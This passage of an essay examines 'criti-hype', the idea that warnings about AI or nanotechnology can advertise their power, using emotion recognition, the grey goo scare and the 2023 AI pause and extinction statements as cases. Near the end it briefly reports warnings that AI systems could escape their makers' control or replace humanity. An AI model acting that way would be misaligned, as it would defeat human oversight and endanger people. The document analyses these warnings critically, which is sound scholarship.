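# Criti-hype: how warnings about AI danger can advertise AI capability

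## What criti-hype means and where the term came from

Criti-hype is criticism that relies on, and helps spread, inflated claims about a technology's power. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word in February 2021, and other writers soon applied it to critics of social media, advertising algorithms and artificial intelligence. People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe now face the same charge, because a machine that might end civilisation would have to be very powerful, and power is a selling point for AI companies.

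A smaller example comes from Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon. In 2021 he said he feared that governments could use emotion recognition, software that its makers say can read a person's feelings, to pick out dissidents in public places with extreme accuracy. Most listeners would hear a call to act against a threat to free assembly. But a salesman for emotion recognition could play the same remark to a customer as a senator's word that the product works. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, treats the remark mainly as an advertisement for the technology.

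Sharma uses "Impossible AI" to describe systems that are claimed to perform a task no system could ever perform. Sharma includes emotion recognition because it rests on Basic Emotion Theory, which holds that outward expressions correspond uniformly to inner states and which research has repeatedly contradicted. The senator's worry therefore steers lawmakers towards the wrong remedy. They might ban police from using the software at protests but still let employers use it on job applicants. Worse, Sharma argues, such a ban would lend weight to the manufacturers' claims and speed up use in the sectors it left open. Sharma offers no measurement of this predicted increase.

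Sharma cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of the better approach. Early drafts focused on mass emotional manipulation. Campaigners shifted the debate to the harms of existing emotion recognition software, including its lack of scientific basis, and the final Act banned the software in workplaces and schools. The Act also exempted uses that detect or investigate crime, so the ban doesn't cover something close to the use that worried Merkley. Sharma attributes the weakening of the Act to political compromise, which may be right, but the exemption suggests that attacking a product's validity also has limits.

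### Vinsel's coinage

Vinsel teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vice, which had him as a podcast guest, gives the title of his 2021 essay as *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. His other work helps to explain the complaint, because it gives him reason to be impatient with colleagues who write mostly about what is new. In 2014 he helped found The Maintainers, a research network that studies maintenance, repair and mundane labour, according to his Webstock speaker profile, *Lee Vinsel*. His Places Journal author page, also titled *Lee Vinsel*, lists *The Innovation Delusion*, a book he wrote with Andrew Russell about how an obsession with novelty damages more important work.

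Two papers on AI policy word his definition differently. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes criticism "which both needs and feeds on hype", while Sharma describes criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" of its target. Feeding on hype means depending on it, which "needs" already covers, whereas feeding hype means adding to it. A historian who repeats a company's boast in an unread journal depends on hype without adding to it. The word is a more serious charge in the stronger sense, in which the critic borrows the claim and then spreads it.

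According to Raji and colleagues, Vinsel's example of criti-hype was research on disinformation. Scholars in that field adopted the talking points of the companies they studied, especially the claim that recommendation algorithms can control what people buy or how they vote. The algorithms have little ability to do either, according to the studies that Raji and colleagues cite. They also mention Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for promising to target voters by personality, whose product was "barely better than chance" at giving individuals the right personality scores. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, brought the term to a wider public in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, after Barack Obama used a speech at Stanford to blame "the algorithm" for the rise of conspiratorial thinking. Doctorow agreed that the big technology companies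 were central to that rise, but he rejected the idea that they had brainwashed people with machine learning. In his view, critics give the companies "a giant boost" each time they repeat that story. He makes the same objection to Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism and the documentary *The Social Dilemma*.

Raji and colleagues also widened the term to include the unspoken assumption that a system works, even where nobody boasts about it. Ethics guidelines, fairness research and draft laws address who controls a system, whether it treats groups equally and whether its decisions can be explained, often without first considering whether it works. Audits of hiring software, for instance, concentrate on whether protected groups pass at no less than four-fifths of the usual rate, and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the software's predictions.

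To show that the assumption often fails, Raji and colleagues gathered 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of a system presented as AI or data-driven reportedly caused harm. Their paper opens with MIDAS, an algorithm Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Because they selected cases of failure, the collection shows many ways AI can go wrong, but not how often it does. The cases are still enough to make it reasonable to ask first whether a system works.

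### Wishful worries and the choice of topic

The companion phrase, "wishful worries", is two years older. The historian David Brock used it in 2019 for problems that would be nice to have, as opposed to the "actual agonies" people have now. A set of course readings from SuperHi lists his three examples: which basic income to pay once robots do all the work, how to fight boredom in very long lives, and what ethical dilemmas people will face once neurotechnology has turned them into near-superheroes. Each problem arises only if the technology succeeds, so anyone who debates it has already assumed that the technology will work.

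Raji and colleagues, who cite Vinsel's essay for the phrase, apply it to fears that come true only once a technology works, or works "too well". They call one such fear, that people will lose control of a highly intelligent agent, "extremely premature". This use shifts the meaning a little, because nobody would find it nice to have that problem. What remains of Brock's idea is the precondition that the technology works, which holds for every danger from a powerful tool, including dangers that turned out to be real. H. G. Wells's *The War in the Air* (1908) presupposed flying machines far more advanced than those of its time, and the bombing of cities soon followed.

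Vinsel returned to the subject in April 2024 with an essay on how critical researchers choose what to study. Neil Selwyn, a professor of education at Monash University in Australia, summarised it in *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post on the blog Critical Studies of Education & Technology. Vinsel complains that researchers who say they care about harm to vulnerable people keep writing about "barely existing" technologies, which cannot be causing much of that harm. They respond to product launches with counterarguments, and their profession rewards them with citations, book contracts and grants.

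Selwyn admits that he is tempted to write critiques of emotion-detecting AI and brain-wave headbands in classrooms, even though schools hardly use either. He thinks many education technology firms have no real aim to deploy such things at scale and develop the idea to attract investment, so a scholar who attacks the idea at length keeps the hype going, only "in dystopian rather than utopian tones". *Research as Resistance* (2025) argues similarly that academics in human-computer interaction may profit from a hype cycle much as early investors do, and that their criticism and worry add to a conversation centred on the technology and its valuation.

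Vinsel's remedy is to start with suffering and trace it back to any technologies that contribute to it. He gives the example of Julia Ticona, who recruited precarious workers in phone shops, petrol stations and convenience stores and slowly learned how they used mobile phones in their working days. Her participants pointed her to the harm of being tied into a digital labour market that profits from inequality, whereas other researchers had worried about people without access to the latest apps.

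Researchers who followed this rule would have to wait for harm to occur. Selwyn concedes some value in watching for threats that have not yet arrived, though he doubts that scathing articles kept emotion monitoring out of schools. It is also hard to decide which technologies barely exist. Selwyn's summary gives facial recognition as an example of an emerging innovation, yet Raji and colleagues had listed a case of harm from it two years before Vinsel's essay: police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams on a false facial recognition match. Nor is it criti-hype merely to study a technology that few people use. A scholar could write a book on brain-wave headbands and accurately report that hardly any pupils wear them, which would at worst be a poor use of time.

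### What counts as hype

A warning can only be criti-hype if the claim it borrows is hype, and definitions of AI hype appear to differ on whether the claim must be false. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes the philosopher Adriana Placani, who defines hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", which suggests a false claim. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) counts a claim about capability or performance as hype if it lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means reproducible research whose result holds outside the original experiment and is described exactly by its authors. For example, a high score on a multiple-choice test does not justify claims of language understanding. Theoretical support means a proof from statistics or mathematics.

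By Thais's definition, a claim can be hype and still come true. One of Thais's examples is the claim that language models will soon replace human writers. Thais grants that financial pressures make this "entirely possible", whatever the models' proven abilities. This seems the better way to use the word, because someone who guesses right about a machine still had no grounds for the claim. AI hype is best understood as claims about what AI can do that go beyond the evidence. But Thais's standard of evidence is too strict for claims about the future. Nobody can run an experiment on a machine that does not exist, and hardly any forecast follows from a theorem, so nearly every forecast would count as hype, however cautious.

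It therefore helps to separate three kinds of capability claim, meaning claims about what an AI system can do, now or later. Emotion recognition can illustrate all three.

- A present-capability claim is about systems that exist today: "This software can pick dissidents out of a crowd." A proper test can settle it. When Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2017 that the vision of self-driving cars was achievable "right now", he made a claim of this kind.
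- A claim about the future gives a capability that systems do not yet have: "In ten years the software will be able to do it." The evidence consists of trends, the record of earlier forecasts, and reasons to think the task possible at all. If Sharma is right that no system can read emotions in this way, the forecast is as wrong as the boast.
- A conditional warning says what harm may follow if a capability arrives: "If software could read disloyalty in a face, police states would use it to make arrests." It can be true even if nobody ever builds the software, though it is then idle.

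According to Sharma, Merkley was worried about the present. Many arguments go wrong because people answer one kind of claim with evidence about another. If today's software fails a trial, that refutes the boast about what it can do now and is some evidence against the forecast, but it doesn't affect the conditional warning.

Criti-hype also differs from alarmism. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026) contrasts alarmism with hype and quotes the philosopher Kristen Intemann, who defines it as statements that are "inappropriately pessimistic, exaggerating risks and uncertainties". Criti-hype exaggerates a technology's power, and the danger it warns of may follow logically from that exaggerated power.

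### The charge as four claims

Calling a warning an advertisement makes several claims at once, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets a precedent for assessing them separately. It examines a related argument, that talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from the harms AI does now. According to this argument, such talk has several effects, including more hype and investment. The paper checks whether each effect exists and, separately, whether the talk causes it. For example, it finds that technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but that the power and resources they already had are a more likely explanation than the talk of existential risk.

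The charge of criti-hype, when it is a charge of advertising, needs four claims:

1. The warning states or implies a capability claim.
2. Audiences take that claim in.
3. The sellers of the technology gain as a result.
4. The claim is false, or went beyond the evidence when the warner made it.

Reading and logic can show whether a warning implies a claim about capability, but surveys and experiments are needed to find out what audiences absorb. Money, contracts and laws can show whether sellers gained, and the systems themselves must be examined to find out whether the claim is true. The answers may differ. Merkley's remark implies a capability claim, and a false one if Sharma is right about the science, but it is unknown whether the remark persuaded anyone or sold anything. Critics of Cambridge Analytica repeated a false claim to a very large audience, and the firm shut down in 2018 during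 the scandal, though companies that sell targeted advertising may have fared better. Catastrophe stories can frighten funders as well as attract them, and nanotechnologists feared that grey goo, the scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the living world, would frighten theirs.

Some warnings are not criti-hype because they don't make the technology sound capable. A campaigner who says that MIDAS ruined people by accusing them falsely implies that the software did its job badly, which doesn't help a vendor sell it. Other warnings do advertise a product but still aren't criti-hype. If a locksmith warns the public that a cheap tool opens most front doors, and it does, the warning is free advertising and the tool's maker may sell thousands. It isn't criti-hype, because it doesn't exaggerate what the tool can do.

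Judging whether a claim about AI capability is hype requires knowing when it was made. In 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, Raji and colleagues wrote that concern about language models centred on "hyped narratives" of their ability to generate hyper-realistic content for misinformation campaigns, although they called the threat credible. Few people would now dispute that ability, but whether those who asserted it in 2022 were hyping it depends on the evidence they had then.

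None of the four claims mentions a motive, though people who accuse others of criti-hype often do. Vice introduced its episode with Vinsel by remarking that people say new technologies could ruin us all "when they're selling something". *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records critics who accused Elon Musk of raising the alarm to win the technical race or to increase sales. The survey replies that Musk had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of using the alarm to win the race. If that reply works, it clears him only of insincerity. A sincere donor can still overstate what machines can do, and his customers can believe him. As far as anyone has suggested, Merkley had no emotion recognition to sell, and Selwyn counts himself among the researchers tempted by the hype. A company with a strong motive to exaggerate may also be describing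 its product accurately, and the way to find out is to test the product.

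## Grey goo: what a catastrophe story did to nanotechnology

Nobody had built the machine in the grey goo story, so nobody could test it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler complained that industry still handled atoms "in unruly herds", by pounding and cooking them. He proposed molecular-scale machines called assemblers, which would follow a program to pick up smaller molecules and bond each one to a chosen spot. His main evidence that this could work was that living cells already do something like it. A ribosome follows the instructions in a strand of RNA to join amino acids in order, and the chain folds into a working protein. Drexler expected engineers to design protein machines first and then use those to build machines from tougher materials. Eventually, he thought, they would have an assembler that could make almost anything the laws of nature allow, including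 more assemblers.

The plan depended on machines that copy themselves, because a single assembler would be far too slow. The chemist Richard Smalley, writing in *Scientific American* in 2001, calculated that one machine placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of anything. But thirty rounds of copying would turn one machine into a billion, and sixty would produce a billion billion. Grey goo is the same process when nobody can stop it. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that would eat anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". His promise and his warning both depended on self-copying, and he put them in one sentence when he wrote that with assemblers "we will be able to remake our world or destroy it".

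For over a decade, few people outside science fiction took much notice. *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005), a history of American nanotechnology policy, counts at least 37 novels about nanotechnology between 1985 and 2000. The popular press rarely used the word in those years, and only 183 times in 1999.

### How the scare grew

In April 2000 Robert Freitas, a research scientist at Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers, worked out how fast the catastrophe could happen. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, starts from a single replicator of about 70 million atoms, with a mass M₀ of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Suppose that the replicators need a time τ to make their own mass in new machinery, and that every new part starts work at once. The total mass after time t is then

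M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

Freitas assumed diamond-like machines built largely of carbon. Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter, so the growth must stop at about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, or about 7 × 10³² times the starting mass. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 76, so the biosphere would last for 76 replication times. Freitas thought 100 seconds was a reasonable value for the replication time τ, which gives 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

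The 100-second figure came from a design on paper, and even the fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to reproduce. Replicators working at bacterial speed would still finish in a day or two, though, because their growth is exponential. The formula also depends on the far more important assumption that replicators could live on every kind of plant and animal, wherever the wind took them. The fastest bacteria can't do this, since they digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity.

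Freitas then calculated what would slow the replicators down. On a wind of 10 metres a second, replicators from one release site would need about a month to spread around the globe, though an attacker with a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulphur might slow replication by a factor of up to 41. Replicators would also give off waste heat. Those slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to finish, and faster ones would run hotter, so monitors could detect them sooner. Freitas concluded that defenders would have time to act, and that such machines were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". So in the most detailed account of the catastrophe, he also argued that people could manage the technology.

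Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, disagreed, and he had a much larger audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a 1998 meeting with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his optimism about the same technologies. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots are more dangerous than bombs because "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". Drexler had regarded replication as manageable, but Joy thought it intrinsically uncontrollable and called for "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should give up some lines of research. The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* both covered the essay.

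Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy had tunnel vision, following each technology along its own path and leaving out the laws, markets and protests that divert it. They recalled R. M. Langer, a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would heat homes and power family rockets, and called the remaining obstacles "difficulties of detail". On nanotechnology, they argued that simulations had shown the devices were feasible in theory, but nobody had laid out a route from a simulation to a working system. They also argued that replicators need the right surroundings, and that any artificial ones would start out weak and dependent on a carefully controlled environment, so people could control the machines by controlling the environment. This directly answers the assumption behind Freitas's formula. It doesn't rule out a hardy replicator, but the burden of proof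 is on whoever says that engineers could build one.

The story soon reached people who had read none of these authors. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), a US bestseller, featured swarms of tiny, flying, evolving robots that infect people and, according to University of Toronto Magazine, cause them to melt. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The prince wrote the following year that he had never used the phrase and did not believe self-replicating robots would one day devour the planet. He did have concerns about nanotechnology, but journalists had linked them to grey goo because it was the one danger people already knew about.

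### Smalley's objections and Drexler's retreat

Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of buckyballs, spherical molecules of carbon. He raised two objections to the assembler. When two molecules react, a dozen or so neighbouring atoms take part as well, and an assembler would have to hold all of them to control the result. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there isn't room for enough of them. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom bonded to a finger strongly enough to be carried might not come off when it arrived.

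In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. His assembler would carry a reactive molecule to the right place and leave the rest to ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but said they work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. He asked what chemistry would give the machine the same control without water. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would provide it and that he had set out the designs elsewhere.

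Smalley's argument is strong against a machine that grips every atom, but weaker against molecular replicators in general, because bacteria are molecular replicators. The open question was whether dry, diamond-like replicators could be built. Freitas's calculation and most of Drexler's grander promises depended on them, and Smalley and Drexler could not settle the question by letter.

In his last letter, Smalley turned from chemistry to accuse Drexler of frightening children: "You and people around you have scared our children." He had spoken to about 700 pupils in Texas and then read the 30 best entries in an essay competition called "Why I am a Nanogeek". Nearly half of the writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about what the machines would do.

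Six months later Drexler gave up the self-replicating assembler. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that large-scale molecular manufacturing didn't need free-standing machines that copy themselves. A factory could fix its tiny machines in place and supply them with special materials, so that they couldn't move around or consume anything else. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about the paper, called such manufacturing "inherently safe" but allowed that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, blamed an "overactive fear of grey goo" in its own release, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004).

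Drexler no longer warned of a grey goo accident, but he still expected molecular factories to transform manufacturing. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for Times Higher Education, he called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" but said that advanced nanotechnologies still raised serious concerns. He complained that an Australian newspaper had reported, two sentences apart, that he saw nothing to fear from nanotechnology and that he feared its use in weapons.

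The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their report, which the British government had commissioned, in July 2004. They had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanorobots were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or companies in building them. They gave much more attention to manufactured nanoparticles, which people might inhale and which companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen, and recommended that regulators treat these particles as new substances. In the terms Vinsel would later use, they focused on a technology people already encountered rather than one that barely existed.

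### Did the scare spread belief in molecular machines?

Grey goo meets the first of the four conditions for criti-hype because the warning implies a claim about capability. A machine can't eat the biosphere unless it can digest almost anything and copy itself in the open. Drexler described what might happen if engineers built such machines and made no preparations. Joy's readers could easily overlook that "if", a mistake that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann later criticised in writing on the ethics of nanotechnology. But even Drexler's conditional warning assumes the machines are possible, since otherwise there would be nothing to prepare for.

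It is harder to say whether audiences absorbed the claim, though they did hear more about nanotechnology. Bennett and Sarewitz found that press mentions of the word rose from 183 in 1999 to 423 in 2000 and passed 1,750 in 2003. They rank Joy's essay as perhaps equal in importance to the launch of the federal government's National Nanotechnology Initiative in the same year. They also suspect that universities publicised their research harder once there was more money to compete for. It is impossible to tell from the count how much each of these contributed, and it includes articles about any kind of nanotechnology, most of which had nothing to do with assemblers.

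Surveys suggest that most people missed the coverage. In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie published the first representative telephone survey of American opinion on nanotechnology, with 1,536 respondents. More than four in five had heard little or nothing about it. They expected more benefits than risks, and felt hopeful rather than worried. Asked which of several risks it was most important to avoid, respondents most often chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices, although the list included self-replicating robots. In a British survey for the Royal Society's report, carried out after the headlines about Prince Charles, only 29% said they had heard of nanotechnology, and 19% could offer any definition. Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, pointed out that a few million of the several hundred million Americans read the magazines that covered nanotechnology, and judged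 that the United States had had practically no public awareness of the subject, let alone a public reaction to it.

These figures are evidence against the idea of a frightened public, but they don't show whether the people who did hear the story came to believe in assemblers. Testing that would have required asking similar groups, some who had heard the story and some who hadn't, whether such machines were feasible, and none of these surveys did. The essays Smalley read come closest, since belief and fear appeared together in them. But he read only the best entries from children keen enough to enter a contest for nanogeeks, and their belief in nanobots may have come from Drexler's promises, or from novels and games, before anybody told them to be afraid.

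Joy got his alarm from Kurzweil, an enthusiast. The belief that the machines were coming thus passed from someone promoting them to someone warning about them, the opposite of what the charge of criti-hype would lead us to expect, although Joy then passed it on to a much larger public.

### Did the scare bring in money?

Federal spending through the National Nanotechnology Initiative more than tripled, from $270 million in 2000 to $961 million in 2004, according to Bennett and Sarewitz. Joy, Crichton and the British newspapers were spreading the scare during the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show that fear attracted the funding.

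Joy's essay can't have caused the initiative's launch, because the government had unveiled the initiative some months before the essay came out. The National Science Foundation had started its first nanotechnology programme in 1991, with about $6 million. An interagency group began planning in 1998, and the initiative's promotional brochure appeared in 1999. The essay might still have affected the later funding increases.

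There are also many explanations for those increases that don't depend on anyone worrying about grey goo. Jones (2011), a physicist who worked in the field and advised a funding agency, gives several in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, though he warns that his account isn't a systematic study. He mentions fear of losing a technological race to China, and businesses looking for a new investment theme after biotechnology and the internet. Universities had begun to care more about patents, which gave physical scientists a reason to make devices. Many researchers also relabelled their existing work once money was available under the new name. Britain had had a government nanotechnology programme since 1988, long before the scare.

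Government spending is further evidence that the scare did not sell officials on assemblers. Toumey notes that the government distanced itself from Drexler's agenda and concentrated on materials, medicine and information technology, where products seemed closer. Had officials been persuaded, one would expect a large programme to build assemblers, or at least to find out whether an enemy could. The National Science Foundation spent about $10 million on studying nanotechnology's effects on society in the first four years, less than 0.4% of all federal nanotechnology spending. Even that is hard to credit to Joy's essay, because the initiative had promised such research from the beginning, following the example of the Human Genome Project. In 1999 a presidential advisory committee co-chaired by Joy had recommended similar work for information technology.

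The scare may still have helped indirectly, by making nanotechnology sound important to people who controlled budgets. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, cites Kate Marshall's argument that catastrophe stories contributed as much to the field's development as utopian ones did, but doesn't measure that contribution. Useful evidence would include testimony from officials who raised a budget because of the scare, or a comparison with countries that funded the field but had no scare. Without such evidence, we can't rule out that spending would have risen as fast or faster if Joy had never written about grey goo.

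### Researchers disowned the story

Most people with something to sell behaved as if grey goo were bad for business. Mihail Roco, who directed the national initiative, and Smalley, its most famous scientific supporter, were openly hostile to Drexler's ideas. Bennett and Sarewitz report that advocates of nanotechnology set out from the start to discredit Joy. Some said self-replicating nanobots were impossible, and others said nobody could stop the advance of knowledge anyway. The criticism kept the scenario out of most mainstream discussion of nanotechnology's effects.

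Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that scientists had a political motive for denying that uncontrollable replication was possible, because admitting it would have made a strong case for stopping some research, which they couldn't accept. They admit that they are speculating, and Smalley also had chemical reasons, which are right or wrong whatever his motives were. But if Bennett and Sarewitz are right, the scare gave sellers an incentive to play the technology down, because it might have led to a ban. Critics who make the usual charge of criti-hype miss this incentive when they assume that sellers welcome any warning that makes their product sound powerful.

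The researchers had some reason to worry about bans. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits Joy's essay with alerting many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades, and notes that one group, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Joy's essay wasn't the only reason for ETC's interest. Its director had published a long piece on nanotechnology in 1999, and the group was mainly concerned with who would profit and whether the materials were toxic. But ETC had also been central to the campaign against genetically modified crops, and promoters of nanotechnology knew how that campaign had gone. Brown and Duguid give the example of StarLink, an engineered maize whose licence earned its maker less than $1 million, while contamination of other crops was costing the company hundreds of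 millions.

Drexler's own side seems to have lost the most. In the anniversary edition of *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States, which he blamed on the reaction to a public misreading of his book. He is not a neutral witness, and the work may also have gone without funding because chemists thought it wouldn't work. But his complaint fits the pattern of spending, since the people who wanted to build assemblers got little of the federal money, even though the assembler was the technology the scare came closest to advertising.

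So the third claim, that sellers gained, is false for assemblers as far as anyone can tell, and nobody has shown it for nanotechnology as a whole. Some people did gain, including Crichton, who sold many books.

Nobody has built a free-living mechanical replicator of the kind Drexler described, but whether the capability claim was hype depends on what people knew at the time. Living cells, some detailed designs and some simulations gave them a fair reason to think about molecular machines in 1986 or 2000. That evidence did not justify confidence that such machines would be built, still less that they would thrive on leaves and soil. Joy went well beyond the evidence when he wrote as if the only remaining question was whether to stop. Freitas, who had done the arithmetic, was more careful. The claim about accidents also looked weaker once Drexler himself had said that nobody needed machines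 of that kind.

### The same claims in promotion and alarm

López explains why the promise and the threat were so hard to separate. He borrows a term from the study of science fiction, the novum, which is the one invented thing that sets a fictional world apart from ours, such as a time machine. The writer assumes it exists and works out everything else from it. The result is convincing because it is consistent, and the reader stops asking whether the novum itself is possible. This is harmless in a novel, but López argues that Drexler used the same device in what he offered as a forecast, in which the assembler arrives and abundance and long life follow from it.

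López finds the device in official publications as well as in Drexler's work. He examines a report, co-edited by Roco, from a 2001 workshop sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. Its novum is the merging of nanotechnology with biology, computing and brain science, and the predicted results include the end of poverty and direct communication between brains. López thinks direct communication between brains is close to science fiction even by Drexler's standards.

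A future built this way is hard to criticise from outside, because its promoters can answer every objection with another marvel that follows from the same premise. The easiest reply is to keep the premise and change the ending. López gives Joy's essay and Drexler's own chapter on grey goo as examples. He therefore thinks catastrophe stories come less from ignorance or fear of technology than from the form of the promises. He also thinks they make poor criticism, because they leave the premise, which is the weak point, unchallenged. Jones similarly says that even opponents of nanotechnology implicitly accept that it will have sweeping effects.

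The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) observes in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious* that enthusiasts call nanotechnology a revolution when they want money or admiration. When the public becomes nervous, they say it is nothing new, because car tyres have always contained tiny carbon particles and Roman glassmakers used nanosized metals. They also say that nobody can stop the technology, so regulation is pointless, but that it will not arrive without more public funding. Sparrow adds in a footnote that critics tend to use the same claims roughly in reverse, stressing the revolution when they want people to be afraid.

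Sparrow is less concerned with whether the claims are true than with the same speakers choosing whichever one suits the occasion. He allows that someone could reconcile the claims with some care, since a technology might be revolutionary in one use and dull in another. Promoters could sell a revolution without replicators. Smalley rejected assemblers, yet he told Congress, quoting Roco with approval, that nanotechnology would match the combined influence of microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and man-made polymers.

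López and Sparrow show that promotion and alarm can support the same claim without any cooperation between the people who write them. Joy didn't need to work for the National Nanotechnology Initiative to tell the public that molecular engineering would remake the world, and the Initiative's director told them the same thing despite intensely disliking the Drexler scenario. Neither López nor Sparrow shows that the alarm increased sales. They read texts, and a premise shared by two texts isn't evidence of which readers believed it or who paid for it.

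### What carries over to AI

Much of this applies to warnings about AI. A critic who accepts a company's forecast of what its technology will do, and disputes only whether the outcome will be good, leaves the forecast unexamined. Funding that rises while people are afraid may be rising for other reasons. And companies selling AI may respond to a frightening story as Roco and Smalley did, by rejecting the danger while still promising a revolution.

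The main difference between the two cases is that AI systems exist, whereas the replicators were never built. Smalley and Drexler had to argue about the fingers of an imaginary machine. If someone warns that an AI model can break into computers, other people can have it attack a test network and count how often it succeeds. The test may be badly designed, and success on it doesn't prove that the model could break into a real network, but the two sides at least have something to measure. Forecasters can also compare earlier and later models to see how fast AI has improved. Nobody ever built a first assembler, so there was no trend to extend. Warnings about AI systems that don't exist yet share part of Drexler's difficulty, because trends can change and a future system may need abilities that no present one has.

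Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy shows how much this difference matters, because it also covered AI. They mocked natural language processing as "forever-just-around-the-next-corner" and said that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or learning abilities of a five-year-old. They added that experts at a 2000 conference on humanoid robots had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. Their diagnosis of tunnel vision was a good one for the nanobot forecasts, but it also led them to treat conversation with computers as a remote prospect, and ordinary people now talk to computers every day.

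## How critics turned the charge on AI extinction warnings

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. By the summer of 2023, two public statements had turned the idea that AI might end civilisation from a specialist worry into headline news. Critics had already accused the people behind both statements of advertising the technology they claimed to fear. Critics made the accusation again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI "could kill us all".

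### What the two statements claimed

The first was an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. By early May it had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the chief executive of Stability AI, which had AI products of its own.

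Two passages in the letter clearly make claims about what AI can do now. One is that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". The other is that laboratories are racing to deploy "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their makers can understand, predict or reliably control. The second is criticism as well as praise, since few customers want a machine nobody can control. In the most alarming passage, which is about the future, the institute asks whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But it introduced its questions in the same sentence as the claim about human-competitive systems, so the letter barely separates GPT-4 from the end of civilisation.

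A footnote cites two papers to support the claim about human-competitive systems, one by OpenAI and the other by researchers at Microsoft, which had announced in January that it would invest $10 billion in OpenAI. The institute had therefore relied on the seller and the seller's largest backer for its account of what the product could do. Vinsel had criticized disinformation research for the same practice.

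The second statement, 22 words long, came out on 30 May 2023. In it, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no claim about what AI can do now. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) places the danger in "advanced, future AI systems", and Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, wrote in the *New York Times* that the technology "might one day" threaten humanity's existence. A hurried reader could still take "AI" to mean ChatGPT, because the statement doesn't specify a date or a kind of system.

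### Replies to the pause letter

The first work cited in the pause letter's footnotes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Its authors, who include Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded.

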